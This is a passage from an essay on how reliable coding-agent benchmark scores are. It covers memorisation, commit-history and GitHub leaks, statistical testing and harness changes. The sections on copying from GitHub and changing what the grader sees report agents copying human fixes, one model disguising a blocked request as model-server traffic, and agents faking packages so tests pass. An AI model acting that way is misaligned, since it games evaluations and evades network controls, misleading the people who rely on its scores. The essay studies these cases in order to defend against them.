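In the first row, where the model had to name every file a fix changed, it did about five times as well on Verified as on BeetleBox. That task is harder when a fix changes many files, and the gap narrows a lot when one correct file is enough. With a list of the files, the model did almost as well on the January issues as on Verified. Much of its advantage on Verified may therefore have come from knowing the file names in SWE-bench's 12 projects, which it could have learned from their code without seeing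 the fixes.

Other experiments come closer to testing memory of the fixes. Liang and colleagues showed eight models the lines of code just before a changed passage, without the issue, and had them continue. The share of Verified's tasks in which a model reproduced at least one changed passage exactly ranged from 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). Since many fixes in Verified are only a line or two long, some of these matches could be good guesses. Liang and colleagues also removed whole functions and had the models rewrite them. In Claude 4 Opus's versions, 34.9% of the five-token sequences matched the human code on Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects.

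### What memory is worth in points

A model that quotes a deleted comment must have seen it, but the quote doesn't show how many points that exposure added to its score. The model might have been able to work out a memorized fix anyway, or it might never reproduce in an ordinary run what GPT-5 drew out of it over 15 turns. To measure the gain, researchers need to run the same agent on the same tasks while making what it memorized less useful.

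Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, reordering the functions and rewriting code near the fix in a different style. Their software also renamed files, functions and classes, so that Django's `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`, and translated the agent's commands back to the original names. They ran the tests on the reordered and rewritten code to confirm that the bug was still there and nothing else had broken.

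On disguised versions of the Verified tasks, GPT-5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Rewording the issues made little difference, while changing the names alone lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Agents also needed more actions. In one Django task, an agent produced the same patch in both versions but took 217 actions in the disguised repository and 37 in the original.

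Strange names might make any code harder to work with, even code the model has never seen. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. It scored 17.27% both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the disguise doesn't make unfamiliar code harder to fix. However, 17.27% is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had reduced passes by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and chance could hide a difference that small.

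The estimate of 6 to 14 points also covers more than memory of fixes. A model that knows how Django is organised will work faster on new Django issues too, and a company that uses Django would count that as skill. On the other hand, the estimate may miss some memory of fixes, because a model might still recognise a famous issue despite the disguise. I read the estimate as the value of familiarity with these projects, for models well below the best of late 2026.

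OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of memorised fixes on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The repairs that led to V2 are also evidence against memorisation having a large effect on scores. Every agent setup had failed some tasks until Dan and colleagues added missing details to the instructions, and an agent that remembered the human fixes could have supplied those details itself. Neither finding rules out vaguer memories, and the fixes in V2 are older than the models that now score 99%.

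### Fixes in the repository's own history

Most projects record their changes with a program called Git, which stores each change as a commit. A benchmark sets the agent's copy of the repository to its state before the fix, but later commits can remain there. An agent that reads the project's history, as programmers often do, may find the human fix. Users reported this leak in SWE-bench in 2025 and later in SWE-bench Pro.

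Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on Pro's 731 public tasks in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran each model five times on the original repositories and compared the results with runs on copies with the later commits removed. The table shows the results for some of the models.

| Model | Later commits present | Later commits removed | Difference (points) |
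|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 43.39% | 14.36 |

Most of the 13 closed models that Gupta and colleagues tested gained less than a point from the leak, but it could still mislead someone choosing between models. Opus 4.6 scored almost three points higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, when the later commits were present, but about three points lower without them.

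In 5.33% of cases, GPT-5.4 opened the commit containing the fix and then passed. Removing the later commits lowered its score by only 3.32 points, so it could probably have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix.

The harness can also affect how often a model looks up the answer. When Gupta and colleagues added an instruction to consult the commit history before editing, Qwen3.6 27B's score rose from 51.4% to 66.8% on the original repositories, which included later commits. With those commits removed and no such instruction, it scored 49.7%. Consulting the history is useful in real work, so a developer could add the instruction in good faith and gain 15 points, mostly from answers that no real user's repository would contain.

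Gupta and colleagues used the cleanest remedy, deleting everything after the starting point and keeping the earlier history. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) uses a blunter rule where two commands for reading history can't be disabled, counting an otherwise successful run as a failure if the agent used either one. This also penalises an agent that only looked at old commits. The paper also bars agents from the web, even though some issues then lose information because they link to images or other pages.

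### Copying from GitHub

An agent with internet access can find the fix online even if the repository's history doesn't contain it. While repairing Pro, Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed frontier model had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks.

The 351 tasks are 48% of the 731, but copying added fewer than 48 points to the score because the model could solve about two thirds of them without GitHub. It failed the other 114 without GitHub, and these are worth 15.6 points. Some of those failures may be due to chance. Others probably came from flawed tests in the original Pro, which a copied patch passes but a correct patch written independently may fail. The 15.6 points are therefore better read as the drop in score on these tasks than as a measure of the model's lack of skill.

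SWE-Bench Pro Verified, the separate repair of Pro, blocks a list of code-hosting websites and hides files that would reveal the tests. Dan and colleagues report that with these leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. They don't say how many attempts these counts cover. If the model tried each of the 731 tasks once under each condition, its score fell by 23.4 percentage points.

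Chance would produce about equal numbers of changes in each direction, so the excess of 171 lost passes is strong evidence that the blocks had an effect. The V2 team's count can't be checked this way because it follows only the tasks on which the model had copied. This makes 25.4 the closer counterpart to V2's 15.6. Neither figure is a standard correction for old Pro scores, because agents differ greatly in how often they look for answers.

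For V2, Dan and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 with the network open as well. It contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. Opus 5 copied far less than the earlier model did, perhaps because it behaves differently or because the repaired instructions gave it less reason to look elsewhere.

The official V2 results come from what Dan and colleagues call the locked protocol, which cuts off all network access except to the model. They also disable any web search the harness would run elsewhere, and the repositories contain no commit with the fix. The protocol stopped all the visits to code hosts. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to the model's server, and the protocol blocked that too. Cutting off the network is safer than blocking a list of sites, because a list works only if it includes every place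 that might have a copy of the fix.

Opus 5 therefore can't have scored 99.4% on V2 by downloading the fixes. But agents in real use can usually read documentation and search the web, so the lock also removes a legitimate part of the job.

### Changing what the grader sees

The original Pro ran its tests on the same machine that the agent had just used. The grader restored the test files but not the other software on the machine. Dan and colleagues showed the danger with a scripted agent that received full marks by changing a program the grader relied on, without changing any source code.

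Real agents were less blatant, but some made fake versions of outside software packages that they needed for a task and couldn't download because the network was closed. Gemini did this in three tasks, and Opus 5 and a third model, Inkling, also did it sometimes. The fakes weren't part of the submitted patch, but they made the tests pass on the agent's machine. These may have been clumsy attempts to get the program running, with no intention to deceive, but the grade would have been wrong either way.

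V2 solves this problem by grading the patch a second time on a clean copy of the machine, where all of the faked packages failed. If the two results disagree, the protocol grades the patch twice more on clean machines and takes the majority of the three verdicts.

Re-grading a patch on a clean machine won't catch a fake inside the patch itself, such as an imitation of a missing library. Dan and colleagues search the patches for signs of such fakes, but the search may miss kinds they didn't anticipate. Re-grading also can't detect a remembered fix, because it looks like any other correct patch.

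### New tasks and private ones

The most direct defence against memory is to use issues newer than the model. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which began with 1,319 tasks from 93 repositories and was meant to grow every month. An agent prepares each task's environment, which people used to do by hand. To make old code run, it installs only package versions that existed when the code was current. The best combination tested, the OpenHands harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored significantly lower on SWE-bench-Live than on SWE-bench Verified.

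In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collected 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories in a similar way and used 294 of them for their first benchmark. They run every model themselves in one simple harness with the same prompts, so a developer can't raise its model's score with a better harness or report only the best run.

A lower score on new tasks doesn't by itself measure contamination. In Chen and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4-mini scored 46.8% on Verified and 17.27% on SWE-rebench's tasks from March 2026, a gap of 29.5 points. Disguising the repositories lowered its Verified score by 11.2 points. If familiarity with the repositories adds roughly that much to the score, most of the gap has other causes, such as harder tasks or worse tests.

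Automatic collection probably produces worse tests, because it skips most of the human review. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on OpenAI's human reviews to predict whether a task's tests are fair. It was right for 67% of the examples held back to check it, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

New tasks also go out of date. The first SWE-bench-Live issues date from January 2024 to April 2025, so the training data of a model released in late 2026 may well include their fixes. Replacing the tasks every month solves that, but then a change in the score may come from the tasks and not the agent. For a fair comparison, two agents have to run on the same batch of tasks, and the batch has to be newer than both models.

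Private repositories avoid this cycle as long as they stay private. But outsiders can't inspect private tasks for the kinds of faults OpenAI and Scale AI found in public ones. Testing a commercial model usually means sending it the private code, so the owner has to trust the model's developer not to train on it.

DeepSWE uses tasks written from scratch, so there was no earlier human fix to remember or download. In Gupta and colleagues' harness, with no internet access, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.7% on it, Kimi K3 77.0% and Claude Opus 5 72.6%. Their scores on V2 are 96.9%, 97.5% and 99.4%. DeepSWE may be harder, so the gaps of 19 to 27 points can't be attributed entirely to memory. But Opus 5 scored highest of the three on V2 and lowest on DeepSWE, which is a good reason not to choose an agent by its score on old public issues alone.

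## When is a difference between two scores real?

On DeepSWE's 113 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.7 points more than Kimi K3, a lead of less than one task. Claude Opus 5 trailed both by four to five points, or five to six tasks. The order might have been different with another 113 tasks, or with another attempt at these, because a score depends partly on luck even when the tests are perfect and no answers have leaked.

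### Luck in the tasks and luck in the runs

A benchmark contains a few hundred issues out of the many it could have contained, and another selection would have been a little easier or harder for a given agent. If p is the score and N the number of tasks, the usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

About 95% of the time, a score falls within two standard errors of the agent's true rate, meaning the rate it would reach on an endless supply of similar tasks. At a score of 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points for 500 tasks (√(0.16/500)) and 5.7 points for 50. So a score of 80% on 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate between about 69% and 91%.

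The formula assumes that the tasks are unrelated, so it makes a benchmark built from a dozen projects look more precise than it is. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examines the effect of related tasks on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When the questions were treated as unrelated, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten were too small for the test to resolve reliably. Allowing for similarities within subjects raised that number to six.

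Scores also vary by chance from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses. They ran each combination of settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts. With identical settings, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If a developer runs each version only once, a gain of two or three points may be due to chance.

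Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove this variation. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token, and at 0 the model should always choose the most probable one. But computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and a busy server rarely adds them in the same order twice. In two runs at temperature 0, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's `Paginator` class. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first searched a single file, while the second searched the whole directory and looked at more of the code. The first put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax, and the second solved the task.

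How much does each kind of luck contribute? In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the following for N tasks with n attempts at each:

variance of the score = (τ² + q/n)/N

Here τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rate across tasks. A single attempt at a task with success rate r has variance r(1 − r), and q is the average of this variance over the tasks. With one attempt per task, τ² + q equals p(1 − p), so the simple standard error already includes both the variation between tasks and the variation between attempts at the same task. Running more attempts per task reduces only the q/n term.

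In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, the model DeepSWE-preview (unrelated to the DeepSWE benchmark) averaged 34.4% in one harness. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and the scores of the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so differences between runs accounted for about half of the variance. For Devstral-2, which averaged 63.5% in the other harness, they accounted for about a quarter.

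Dan and colleagues broke down the variation on SWE-Bench Pro V2 differently. They ran three models in three harnesses, with one attempt per task, and calculated how much of the variation in passing or failing each factor explains.

| Factor | Share of the variation |
|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Harness | 0.29% |
| Combination of model and harness | 0.36% |
| Remainder, specific to a task and a run | 65.0% |

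With only one attempt per combination, the remainder includes both luck and any lasting strengths that a model has on particular tasks. The choice of model or harness can still matter despite its small share. The harness clearly affected Inkling's overall score, but knowing the harness would barely help anyone predict whether a particular attempt will pass.

### Only the disagreements count

Suppose a developer changes an agent and its score on the same 500 tasks falls from 80% to 76.8%. If the two versions had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 points, and luck alone would produce a drop of at least 3.2 points about 11% of the time. With shared tasks, a selection that happened to be easy for one version was probably easy for the other too, so the effect of the selection largely cancels out when the scores are compared.

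To use this, the developer sorts the tasks by how the two versions did:

| | New version fails | New version passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version fails** | a | c |
| **Old version passes** | b | d |

The old score is (b + d)/N and the new one is (c + d)/N, so the score has dropped by (b − c)/N. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail don't affect the difference. If the versions are equally good, each remaining task is as likely to be one that only the old version passes (b) as one that only the new version passes (c), like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a drop at least this large is then the probability of getting at least b heads in b + c tosses.

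The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test based on this idea in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it for checking whether a language model has deteriorated, for example after a change that makes it cheaper to run. They calculate the exact coin-toss probability and count only results in the direction of a deterioration:

p-value = [C(b+c, b) + C(b+c, b+1) + … + C(b+c, b+c)] / 2^(b+c)

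C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from m. In the example, suppose the new version fails 33 tasks that the old one passed (b) and passes 17 that the old one failed (c). A fair coin gives 33 or more heads in 50 tosses about 1.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.016, below the customary threshold of 0.05. The same 3.2-point drop that looked like plausible luck now looks like a real deterioration. (The p-value is not the probability that the new version is fine. It is the probability of a result at least this bad if the versions are equally good.)

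Kübler and colleagues tried the test on models that answer single questions. Rerunning Llama 3.1 8B with the same command changed 1.3% of its 25,282 results from right to wrong or the reverse. Storing part of its working memory at lower precision changed 9.0%, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. Another low-precision version changed 8.7% of the results, but about equally in both directions, so it gave no sign of harm. The number of changed results alone is therefore an unreliable measure of whether a model has got worse.

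A test can also miss a real drop. If the true drop is δ, f is the share of tasks on which the versions disagree, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then the chance of detecting the drop at the 0.05 threshold is roughly

Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645)

If two versions of a coding agent get different results on 10% of tasks, a benchmark of 500 tasks has a 68% chance of detecting a true 3-point drop, and one of 50 tasks has a 17% chance. Reaching an 80% chance takes about 690 tasks. If more random variation between runs raised the share of differing results to 20%, the chance with 500 tasks would fall from 68% to 44%. Drops of this size matter, and Anthropic was late to find a 3% drop in its own coding agent.

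For 50 tasks, the approximation overstates the chance of detecting a regression, which is nearer 6%. The two versions would get different results on only about five tasks, and the new version would have to fail all five for the exact test to detect a regression, because failing four of the five gives a p-value of 0.19.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to start with 20 to 50 tasks, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. That is reasonable while effects are large: if a change lowers the score by 20 points, and the old and new versions get different results on 30% of tasks, a 50-task test would detect the drop about four times in five. But a team that keeps the same 50 tasks as its agent matures will miss most smaller drops, and may wrongly conclude that the agent has not got worse.

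Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many tasks as a comparison that ignores the pairing. But several popular calculators report the number of tasks for two separate samples, and a plausible-looking correction for pairing then gives only about half the number the paired test needs. In Kotawala's example, with scores of 65% and 60%, the correction gives 515 tasks when the test needs 1,028.

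### Repeated trials and repeated looks

Running each task several times reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't increase the number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48.25%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, but the correct figure is 7.3 because there were only 20 different tasks. If the developer cares only about those 20 tasks, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty, and the standard error is 2.0 points.

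When each task is run several times, scores have to be compared task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, applies McNemar's test, counting a task as passed only if the agent solved it in every trial. It also uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the number of successes per task. This test ranks the changes by size and checks whether the gains outweigh the losses, so it also takes into account an improvement from one success in three trials to two in three.

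Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs it takes to detect an improvement on a fixed set of 500 tasks. With the typical variation they observed, detecting a 2-point gain with 80% probability takes nine full runs of each version. A 1-point gain takes 36 runs of each, and a 5-point gain takes two. Nine runs of each version come to 9,000 attempts, which would cost about $26,000 at the $2.90 per task that Dan and colleagues report for Claude Code on V2.

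These numbers depend on the agent and the tasks, so Jarmak advises developers to measure how much their own agent's scores vary before trusting a gain of 2 or 3 points. It also helps to check which tasks a gain comes from. In one of Jarmak's comparisons, an agent led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks, with a lead of 0.300 on a single task.

Repeated testing also raises the risk of a false alarm. If a team tests its agent every night and raises an alarm whenever the p-value falls below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 independent nights on which nothing has changed is 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of planned tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The same correction applies when a leaderboard compares many pairs of models.

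If the team doesn't know in advance how many times it will check the results, it can use an "anytime-valid" test, whose error rate holds however often it checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains such tests through a gambler who bets against the claim that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. For the coin-toss test, the gambler could start with $1 and multiply it by 1.3 for every task the new version newly fails and by 0.7 for every task it newly passes. With a fair coin, the average stays at $1 and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching $20 is evidence of a deterioration at the usual 5% level.

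In the earlier example of 33 against 17, the gambler ends with about $13.40. A result that is convincing in a single planned test is therefore not enough for a team that has been checking all along. A threshold that is valid at every check requires more tasks, 2.15 times as many in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro.

### Solving a task once or every time

An agent's average score doesn't show how consistent it is on each task. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 on the same 32 test cases. The model's overall quality score varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. But it passed the formal checks in all five runs on only 15 cases, failed them in all five on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

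Two measures describe this steadiness. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k because a company needs its agent to treat every customer correctly. For a task with a success rate of r:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k  and  pass^k = r^k

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. It has a 42% chance of three successes in a row (0.75³) and a 98% chance of at least one success in three tries.

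Calculating pass@k and pass^k from a success rate is valid for one task, but not for the average of a whole test suite. Suppose an agent always solves 75 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 25. Its average, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 75%, because another attempt never changes the result. The correct method is to calculate each measure for every task and then average. Devstral-2, for example, averaged 63.5%. Raising that to the fifth power gives a pass^5 of 10%, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 49.1%. Its pass@5 was 76.2%, while calculating it from the average gives 99%.

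Even for a single task, raising the observed success rate to a power overestimates, on average, the chance of repeated success. If an agent solved a task in four of five attempts, this method gives 0.8³, or a 51% chance of three successes in a row. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of three attempts that contain no failure. Four of the ten groups meet that condition, so the estimate is 40%. The first method gives a higher figure because it in effect allows the same successful attempt to be counted more than once.

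Weaker agents tend to be less consistent. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but over five attempts it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. On *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests coding agents on work other than fixing issues, the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts (pass@3) is two to three times the share solved in all three (pass^3).

The measures can also show what kind of improvement a change made. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after further training on office tasks such as bookings and banking support. Its average rose by 4 to 15 points in all five areas, but with 20 attempts per task, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. The training apparently made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, but enabled it to solve few new ones.

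### Wrong in the same way five times

An agent can be consistent and still perform badly. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, but only 44% of the patches passed. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five patches failed. The failed patches for the same task resembled one another far more than patches for unrelated tasks did, which suggests that GPT-5 kept repeating the same mistake.

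One such task concerns Astropy, which converts certain arrays to a different type when a user adds them to a table. The human fix removes the conversion. Claude 4.5 Sonnet interpreted the issue as a request to keep the current behaviour and warn users about a future change. It submitted a patch in all five runs, and none passed. GPT-5 made the same mistake five times.

Flaws in the benchmark may have caused some of these consistent failures. No model solved eight of the 50 tasks in any run, and if the flawed tests that OpenAI found were spread evenly over Verified, about eight of every 50 tasks would have them. Anthropic warns that when a strong model fails a task every time over many trials, the task is usually broken. But flawed tasks can't explain all of GPT-5's 19 failures, because another model solved at least 11 of those tasks.

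An agent that fails consistently like this is worse for a user than an erratic one, because neither a second attempt nor a majority vote among five would expose the error. A user who runs an erratic agent several times will see conflicting patches and know to look more closely.

Claude passed 65% of its runs. If it had been equally likely to pass every task, it would have solved about 12% of them in all five runs. It actually solved 27 of the 50 tasks (54%) in all five, because most tasks were either well within its ability or well beyond it.

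### Ranking agents that pass nearly everything

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems pass nearly every valid task, which leaves few disagreements between them for a paired test to use. Disagreements can become scarce well before scores approach 100%, because leading agents tend to solve the same tasks. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the published results of 134 systems submitted to Verified between 2023 and 2025. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and failed the same 51, so only the other 164 could distinguish them.

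Among the top thirty systems, McNemar's test found no significant difference between any system and the one ranked next to it. Neighbours on a crowded leaderboard are bound to be close, and here their scores typically differed by one task, although the typical pair disagreed on 61. Across all 435 pairs in the top thirty, the test found a significant difference in 194, or 41 after a correction for the number of comparisons. The leaderboard could therefore distinguish broad groups, which Liu and colleagues suggest publishing instead of ranks. Their main method gives three groups, with the top eight systems in the first, although failing to find a difference within a group doesn't prove that its members are equal.

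Removing the tasks that the leading systems all pass or all fail doesn't help tell them apart. When Liu and colleagues did this, the spread of the top thirty grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points. The statistical test still showed no significant difference between any neighbours in the ranking, because the removed tasks had never affected its result.

On V2, the top four systems score between 96.9% (GPT-6 Astra) and 99.4% (Claude Opus 5). The simple standard error is unreliable this close to 100% (for a perfect score it would be zero), so Dan and colleagues report a different kind of interval. For Opus 5, it runs from 98.4% to 99.8%. They conclude that small differences among the strongest systems do not reflect differences in capability, and that ranking the top four would require harder tasks.

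Luck easily explains the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which failed four and six tasks. It is a less convincing explanation for the gap between Opus 5 and Astra, which failed 20. Even if the two never failed the same task, a split of 20 to 4 has a p-value of about 0.0008. But a real difference on these tasks may not be a difference in skill, because the two systems ran in different harnesses at different effort levels, and either model may have memorized some of the fixes. Astra scored higher than Opus 5 on DeepSWE's newly written tasks.

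Dan and colleagues also selected a Hard split of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed, to keep the benchmark useful for weaker systems. Scores on it range from 52.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 98.0% for Opus 5, compared with 87.2% to 99.4% on the full set. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are two points apart on the full set, but on the Hard split Astra solves 46 of the 51 tasks and Gemini solves 30.

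The wider range makes such differences easier to see, though it adds no information that the full set lacked. It may also exaggerate them. The tasks were chosen because models had failed them, so a model is at a disadvantage if its failures through bad luck helped to select a task, and a fresh run might narrow the gaps. With 51 tasks, a score near 53% has a standard error of 7 points, so Haiku 5.5 could easily swap ranks with Inkling at 56.9% or Gemini at 58.8%.

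## What makes a coding agent better or worse from one month to the next?

A paired test can show that an agent has got worse, but not why. A product such as Claude Code keeps its name while its developer changes almost everything else about it.

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that training produces, which set what the model can do |
| Serving hardware and software | Sends each request to a machine, runs the model and picks each token |
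| Effort setting | Governs how long the model thinks before it acts |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions with every request |
| Tools | Let the model read, search and edit files and run commands |
| Context handling | Decides how much of the earlier conversation the model still sees |

The harness includes the system prompt, the tools and the context handling, and it usually sets the default effort too. Harnesses differ a lot in these layers. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source harnesses and found that they gave the model from 0 to 37 tools. Among them, they used seven ways of shortening a long conversation.

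The harness also changes much faster than the model. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted 12.4 releases a week for OpenAI's Codex and 10 for Alibaba's Qwen Code, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Most of Qwen Code's 288 releases were previews or nightly builds, but more than 40 were regular versions, released over about 200 days. Many of these programs update themselves or press the user to update, so a developer's agent can change over a weekend without the developer knowing.

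### Changed behaviour and lost capability

People argued about whether models had got worse before coding agents existed. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. When asked whether a number was prime, the March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers took these results as proof that OpenAI had made the model worse.

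Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the study had found a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. The original test used only prime numbers. When they tried composite numbers, the March version classified nearly all of them as prime too, while the June version classified nearly every number as composite. Neither version could test whether a number was prime, and only the usual answer had changed between them. The programs had stopped running largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the study's test tried to run those marks as part of the program.

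A model's capabilities are what it can do with a suitable prompt and settings, while its behaviour is what it does in one particular set-up. If restoring the old prompt or settings also restores the old results, the model still had the capability. Software that ran GPT-4's output directly would have broken in June whether the model had lost a capability or only changed its behaviour. The difference matters for the repair, because a developer can undo a prompt change in minutes but can't retrain a model that quickly.

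### Thirty-five releases with the same model

When an agent gets worse after an update, the cause may be the harness, though users tend to blame the model. Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied this by keeping the model fixed and changing only the harness. They ran Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on their own server so nobody could update it during the study. They tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, from 0.0.10 to 0.10.3, after excluding one in which a bug had disabled much of the toolset. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice, with ten minutes per attempt, for a total of 3,500 attempts.

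The releases solved 30.5% of the tasks on average. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the oldest releases, 0.0.14, scored highest. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested for a trend using Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently one quantity rises with another. The correlation between release order and score was 0.208 (p = 0.23), so scores did not improve significantly across releases.

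The first nine releases used about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest ones about 668,000, an increase of 71%. The correlation between token use and release order was 0.743. Tool calls ranged from 6.9 to 14.3 per task and generally rose with later releases.

Two changes partly explain the extra tokens. The text that the harness sends at the start of a task grew by about 8%, and the newer releases took 18% more turns. The harness resends the whole conversation at every turn, so token use grows faster than the number of turns. Together, the two changes account for an increase of roughly 27% to 39%, so something else must have grown too. Longer tool output is one possible cause. Version 0.1.5, released a day after 0.1.4, included rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool output to the model. It used 52% more tokens than 0.1.4 for the same score of 26%.

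That release had passed all of the project's automated checks. Qwen Code has more than 300 tests, but they check whether the program works, and none has the agent attempt a coding task. A search tool can return correct results and still give the model too much text.

The flat scores are harder to interpret. With only 35 releases, a correlation of 0.208 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.5, which covers both a slight decline and a fair improvement. Some of the ups and downs between releases could also be luck, although Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that they can't be, because the two attempts at a task had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. If attempts disagree 12.3% of the time, a score from two attempts at each of 50 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from luck alone, and the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points.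 The actual scores span 16, so some releases probably did differ, but it's hard to say which.

Between releases 0.5.0 and 0.5.1, the score rose from 27% to 34%, and the paper suggests that a five-line change to the default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its tokens, may have helped. But the rise is two standard errors of the difference, and across 34 steps between releases, chance alone would produce at least one rise that large about half the time.

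### Which releases and which parts of the harness?

Ben Sghaier and colleagues also compared the results with 22 characteristics of each release. Releases in which new features made up more of the changed code scored higher (a correlation of 0.438), but also used more tokens (0.401) and more tool calls (0.360). Releases with a larger share of bug fixes used more tokens (0.367) and showed no clear gain in score. Releases with more refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, scored lower (−0.372).

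These correlations could come from slow trends unrelated to the releases themselves. For example, the strongest correlate of the score was the ratio of bug reports to feature requests, but collecting more bug reports is unlikely to improve an agent. The study therefore also compared each release with the one before it, and none of the 22 characteristics correlated significantly with the change in score. Releases with larger pull requests or more deleted code tended to use fewer tokens (−0.441 and −0.351), and those with more bug fixing tended to use more (0.339).

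Even the token results are shaky. The comparison of neighbouring releases involved 66 correlations. Four had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about three. The paper reports correcting for the number of comparisons, but the p-values it prints for these correlations match the uncorrected ones.

The same problem affects the search for risky components. Ben Sghaier and colleagues divided the harness into ten parts and found two that seemed dangerous to change. The first is the layer that formats requests to the model and interprets its replies. Releases that mostly added code there tended to lose points (a correlation of −0.336, or −0.221 after allowing for the size of the release). The second is context handling, where added code went with higher token use. Changes to security and plug-in code looked safe. But with ten parts, nine characteristics and three measures of quality,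 there are up to 270 possible correlations in each analysis, and the two analyses found five and six. Chance could easily produce that many. It still makes sense to be careful with the first layer, because a mistake there can garble every tool call, but that reasoning rests more on how the software works than on these data.

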